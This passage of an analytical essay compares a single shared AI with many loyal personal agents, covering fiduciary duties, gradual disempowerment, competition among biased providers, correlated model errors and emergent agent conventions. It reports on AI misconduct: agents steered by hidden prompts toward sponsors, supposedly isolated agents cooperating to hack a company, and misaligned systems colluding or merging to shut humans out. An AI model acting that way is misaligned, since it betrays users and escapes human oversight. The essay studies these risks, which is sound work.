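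A small example of such influence already exists. A business that builds on a chatbot can use the system prompt, which users do not normally see, to nudge the chatbot towards sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user can defeat the nudge in twelve models with a short request for a table. This defence is easy, but it helps only people who already suspect a bias. A business could also look for a way to influence users that still works when they ask for a table.

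Kapoor and colleagues prefer agents that answer only to the user, which they call agent advocates. These would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. The proposal depends on public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. Governments would also have to stop platforms from blocking other people's agents and ensure that users can take their data to a new provider.

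Many independent agents would need some supervision. Kapoor and colleagues propose clearinghouses, modelled on the systems that process online payments, to check deals for fraud and collusion and give users a way to complain. They do not expect clearinghouses to turn into new platforms, because each would have one narrow job. That seems right for a new clearinghouse, but one that handled billions of deals would learn a lot about the people making them.

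They also accept some serious objections to agent advocates. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient, as they already do with chatbots. Earlier attempts to reduce the platforms' power have often failed. A company that begins by serving its users may later find it more profitable to serve someone else. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, whoever owns it. User control removes one reason for disloyalty, but an advocate can still drift towards its model's views.

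The law could instead impose duties on the companies that supply agents. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe their users the kind of loyalty that trustees and lawyers owe their clients. A developer that profits from keeping people engaged has a conflict of interest whenever more engagement would be bad for the user, and the paper treats that conflict as a breach even if no harm follows. Developers would have to shield decisions that affect users from commercial pressure and justify in writing any choice that put engagement first. Independent reviewers would examine how developers train and test their systems.

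Such a duty is useful because a user would not have to prove that her agent cost her £0.50 on a particular morning. Reviewers would still need a way to tell whether an agent favours its supplier's customers. Stocker and Lehr call for systems that measure the results of bargaining between agents, and *Project Deal* offers one method. A regulator could give several companies' agents the same bike to sell to the same buyers, including some who advertise with those companies, and compare the prices.

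## Which design fails worse, and whether many agents stay separate

An agent that quietly favours its supplier's advertisers might cost its user 50p on one deal, and she can switch to another agent if she finds out. The same fault in a single shared AI would cost everyone money, and they would have no other agent to switch to.

Suppose any AI system has a 1% chance of a serious fault in its goals. If one system serves a million people, there is a 99% chance that it harms nobody and a 1% chance that it harms them all. If the million people have separate agents whose faults are independent, about 10,000 people will almost certainly get a faulty one. The expected number of victims is the same, but with separate agents about 990,000 people still have working ones, and they can notice the fault, sue the manufacturer and help the victims. If a single system serving everyone is faulty, there may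 be nobody left who can put things right.

The comparison reverses for harms that one bad actor can cause, such as a pathogen attack, which Krier accepts no price could prevent. Suppose 20 companies make agents, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving a gap in its safeguards that would let an attacker through. The attacker can try them all, and the chance that at least one has a gap is 64%, compared with 5% for a single system.

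### Control of a shared AI

Even a shared AI with faultless goals could do great harm if the wrong people controlled it. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and that those people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Most governments also need the taxes that citizens pay out of their earnings. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens, who tend to take less part in politics as a result.

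Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could replace the soldiers, officials and taxpayers that states depend on, and could predict protests early enough to stop them. They are writing about states in general, but a single AI representing all of humanity would be the extreme case. Whoever could change its instructions would need hardly anyone's cooperation, and their opponents would have no other country to flee to.

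A shared AI would also have no rival to correct it. If it underestimated how much diesel fumes harm a child with asthma, the child's mother could complain only to the system that had made the mistake. With separate agents, her own agent could collect measurements and take them to a court.

A defender of the shared AI can reply that it could start small, perhaps by routing trucks in one town, where people could compare the results with those of neighbouring towns and switch it off if it did badly. Arbital similarly suggests leaving coherent extrapolated volition to a project's second advanced AI. A trial in one town would probably catch the mistake about asthma, but it would be less likely to reveal a fault that matters only when the system has much more power, or to show who would try to seize the system once it was worth seizing. As the system expanded, there would also be fewer towns left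 to compare it with.

Another reply is that people could oversee the system. Yudkowsky's Last Judge could reject a bad outcome before the system started, but correcting later mistakes would require continuing oversight by people who could understand and reverse its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could review complex AI decisions without relying on more AI. The reviewers could use systems from a different developer, under a different authority. This would restore some independent checking, but it would require more than one powerful system.

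Narrowing the system's mandate would do more to limit the damage. If a shared AI could only prevent pathogen attacks and enforce climate agreements, its mistaken view of asthma would never affect the street. But preventing pathogen attacks might require it to watch laboratories and inspect what people's agents arrange, and anyone who took control of that surveillance could use it for other purposes. A narrow mandate also gives up most of the intended benefits of impartial weighing, since the residents would have to bargain over the truck again.

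### Losing influence slowly

Dividing power among many agents is safer only while people keep a share of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose that share through "gradual disempowerment", without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner.

At present the economy mostly serves people because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, wages shrink and firms have less reason to produce what people want. Firms that keep people in charge also lose business to competitors that don't.

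Loyal agents would not prevent this. If the household on the truck's street loses the income it used to pay for the detour, the truck comes back, however loyal and skilful the household's agent is. Christiano replied to Critch that loyal agents would see a disaster coming and warn their principals, but a warning is of limited use to principals who have nothing left to bargain with.

In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while making a shrinking share of the decisions. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities even as the economy grows.

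Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Payments from the state would solve the problem of income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living. The state would no longer depend on them, because it could tax AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have to rely on the state to stay on their side.

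*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This is a fair point, since voters losing their wages might demand that governments slow the process or tax it heavily while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country that gave up the economic benefits could fall behind others that did not. They therefore want international agreements, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

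One of their proposed remedies is to give people AI delegates that represent them accurately and can keep up with automated competitors, which is close to Krier's personal agent. A delegate would help someone losing influence because she is slow or badly informed, but someone losing it because nobody needs her work would need rights that others cannot buy or outbid her for, such as a vote or a guaranteed share of output.

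A shared AI could give the interests of a person with no income the same weight as anyone else's. But she would depend entirely on its rule for combining people's interests and on whoever could change that rule. People would give up at once the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear they will lose over decades.

### Competition among disloyal providers

Many providers might protect a user even if none of them is loyal to her. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug.

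Suppose companies A and B each sell a drug, and only one of the two drugs works for each patient. A's drug works for 60% of patients and B's for the rest. The doctor gets 1 for each recovery. Each company also gets 1 for a recovery, plus 1 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and minus 1 if she prescribes its rival's. When a patient needs B's drug, company A gets 1 if the doctor prescribes A's and 0 if she prescribes B's, so it prefers the drug that doesn't work. Company B has the opposite bias. The two biases cancel, so the average of the companies' payoffs always equals the doctor's.

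| What the doctor learns | Company A's average payoff | Company B's average payoff | Doctor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she always prescribes A's drug | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Which drug each patient needs | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

If both companies keep quiet, company B can gain 1.2 by having its system tell the doctor the truth. The same reasoning rules out any other way of misleading her. Whenever she does worse than she could, the truth would raise the companies' average payoff, so at least one of them would gain by telling it.

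The general condition is that the user's utility lies within the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities, meaning that some weighted average of their utilities, with no negative weights, matches hers apart from a constant. Collina and colleagues prove that if the match is never off by more than ε, the user does at most 2ε worse in every Nash equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned AI, even if nobody knows the right weights. The error is doubled for the same reason that the gap between agents' and principals' payoffs was doubled in the delegation games.

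The proof assumes that providers fix their systems' behaviour in advance, and that the user knows how each system behaves and draws the right conclusions from its output. It also assumes that any one provider could tell her all she needs to know, but this assumption is unnecessary if she tests all the systems first and then uses only the best.

Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition with 100 versions of a language model that each rated films from a slightly different prompt. When predicting people's average ratings, the best weighted average of these versions had a mean squared error about 71% lower than the best single version. A simple average did worse than the best single version. These results suggest that a group of flawed systems can contain a good combination, but they don't show that real companies would compete as the theorem requires.

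The providers must also respond to one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose payoffs add up to hers. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would then convict everyone. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones as innocent, which is just credible enough for the judge to acquit them. She averages 5/3, the same as if she had ignored both lawyers and convicted everyone. If the prosecutor took the defence lawyer's strategy into account, he would gain by revealing who was guilty, and the judge would get 2.

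The convex hull condition fails when all the providers are biased in the same direction, because no weighted average can cancel a bias they all share. For example, both drug companies may prefer that a patient take a prescription drug rather than recover through exercise, and every chatbot company may profit when its users spend longer online.

A shared bias also makes collusion worthwhile. If company A is about to make a sale, company B loses nothing by telling the doctor that exercise would work as well. But if they agree to keep quiet and divide the patients between them, both can gain. The theorem covers only cases where one provider changes its behaviour alone, so it does not rule out such a deal.

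Even perfect competition to serve one user leaves out everyone else's interests. Collina and colleagues model a single user, or many who all want the same thing. If twenty providers competed to serve the delivery firm, they might give it excellent advice on how to drive past the child's house at the lowest cost.

### Shared errors

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to serve the user's real interests but make random errors. If there are enough developers and their errors are independent, the errors average out. For a choice between 10 actions in 10 possible situations, their formula requires 415 developers for a 95% chance that the simple average is within 0.1 of the truth for every action in every situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate is cautious and fewer developers might be enough, but only a handful of companies make the most capable models.

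Their errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If errors are equally large, averaging any number of forecasts reduces the typical error by at most 12% when the correlation is 0.77, and by at most 55% when it is 0.2.

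*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially high agreement between models from the same developer. But on one set of tests, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so progress in AI may not solve the problem. Both studies covered factual questions or predictions, and errors about what people value may follow a different pattern.

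In the example with a million agents, shared errors remove much of the advantage of having many. If all the agents run on one model, a fault in that model affects everyone, just as it would with a shared AI. People could still switch to another model if there were a good one without the same fault.

Agents can also develop a bias as a group that none of them shows alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. In each turn, two agents each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five turns, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. Every group still settled on a single letter.

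In one test, agents built on Llama 3.1 could choose Q or M. On their first turn they chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third turn they chose M about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except for swapped letters. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Each meeting between agents strengthened this slight preference, until M became the stronger convention.

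The researchers then added agents that always played the other letter. With one model, 2% of the group was enough to overturn the weaker convention, while with another, overturning a convention could take up to 67%.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models, when asked, answered as if they were playing against one partner. If the models had kept to the first letter that worked, the strategy they described as best, different pairs would have stuck to different letters. Memorisation would also not explain why a few stubborn agents could change the whole group's choice.

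This is a good answer, but the experiments used older models, only one model at a time, and meaningless letters. Conventions about money may form differently. If personal agents developed a shared habit of splitting gains in firms' favour, testing each agent before release might not reveal it. A company that controlled a small share of the agents might also be able to create the habit deliberately.

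### Agents that leave people out

Conventions can arise without anyone intending them, but advanced AI systems might also cooperate against people on purpose. Some people hope to prevent this by playing the systems off against each other, since systems that don't share human goals probably don't share each other's. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this strategy would fail because the systems could negotiate with each other much more easily than with people.

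The essay compares people to a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The powers hate each other, but their envoys meet constantly and understand each other's hints, while the tribe gets only an occasional audience. The first power uses the offer to win concessions from the second. The second learns of the plan and counters with a better offer, and the two divide the land.

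The essay also argues that very capable systems would come to reason in similar ways, because some ways of reasoning are better than others. Each system could then predict what the others would do, and they might cooperate without communicating. People could not join in, because they could not follow that reasoning or prove what they would do.

One commenter on the essay replies that selfish systems have little to hold them together, whereas systems partly aligned with humanity have a natural common cause in human interests, like the Allies in the Second World War. His reply depends on enough of the powerful systems being partly aligned, but the essay assumes that none of them cares about people.

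Loyal agents would each represent a principal's interests in the negotiations, so they would have no reason to cut everyone out. But the argument about speed still matters for people whose agents are only roughly loyal. If the mother checks her agent once a month, it may exchange thousands of offers with the firm's agent between checks, and small departures from her wishes could become settled terms. People with no agent at all would be in much the same position as the tribe.

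Keeping agents apart is also difficult in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had cooperated in hacking the AI company Hugging Face. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 700 agents joined the attack and that most of the activity came from one internal model. Separate agents can therefore start working together without permission, but these agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a buyer's agent would conspire with a seller's.

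### Merging into one agent

An alliance between AI systems might end in a merger. *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that the systems could build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own, and then give it all their resources. The successor would keep the peace and divide the gains fairly between them. Each system would have to verify the successor's goals and stop the others from tampering with it during construction. According to the essay, very capable systems could probably do this, since people already manage to conclude some international treaties.

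Loyal agents might merge for more ordinary reasons. The household's and the firm's agents could hand over to one system that maximised the weighted sum implied by their usual bargain, instead of haggling every morning. If agents everywhere did this, the world would get a shared AI whose weights came from wealth and legal rights rather than from a public decision. At the shared well, A would count for more than B because of her spring, and C would count for nothing. The merger might also make these weights permanent, whereas if the agents kept bargaining, B's position would improve if he found a spring of his own.

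Others expect law and trade to keep the agents separate. On this view, AI systems will get better at coordinating gradually, and some will be better at it than others, so people would see power becoming concentrated well before a full merger and could act to prevent it. Systems with different goals and unequal strength also have good reason to keep to the law, because even the strong usually lose less by trading than by fighting. A group that coordinates unusually well can prosper without overthrowing the law.

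This argument is persuasive for the near future. Many companies that could save money by merging remain separate, and governments block some mergers. It is less reassuring in the long run, because the law protects people best when they have some way to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could come to draft, interpret and enforce laws. The agents might then trade peacefully with one another under rules that left people with very little.

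Principals could guard against mergers by forbidding their agents to hand over authority to a joint successor without explicit consent. Governments could review large mergers of agents as they review mergers of companies. They would find it much harder to spot an informal merger, in which millions of agents kept separate accounts but ran on the same model and followed the same conventions.
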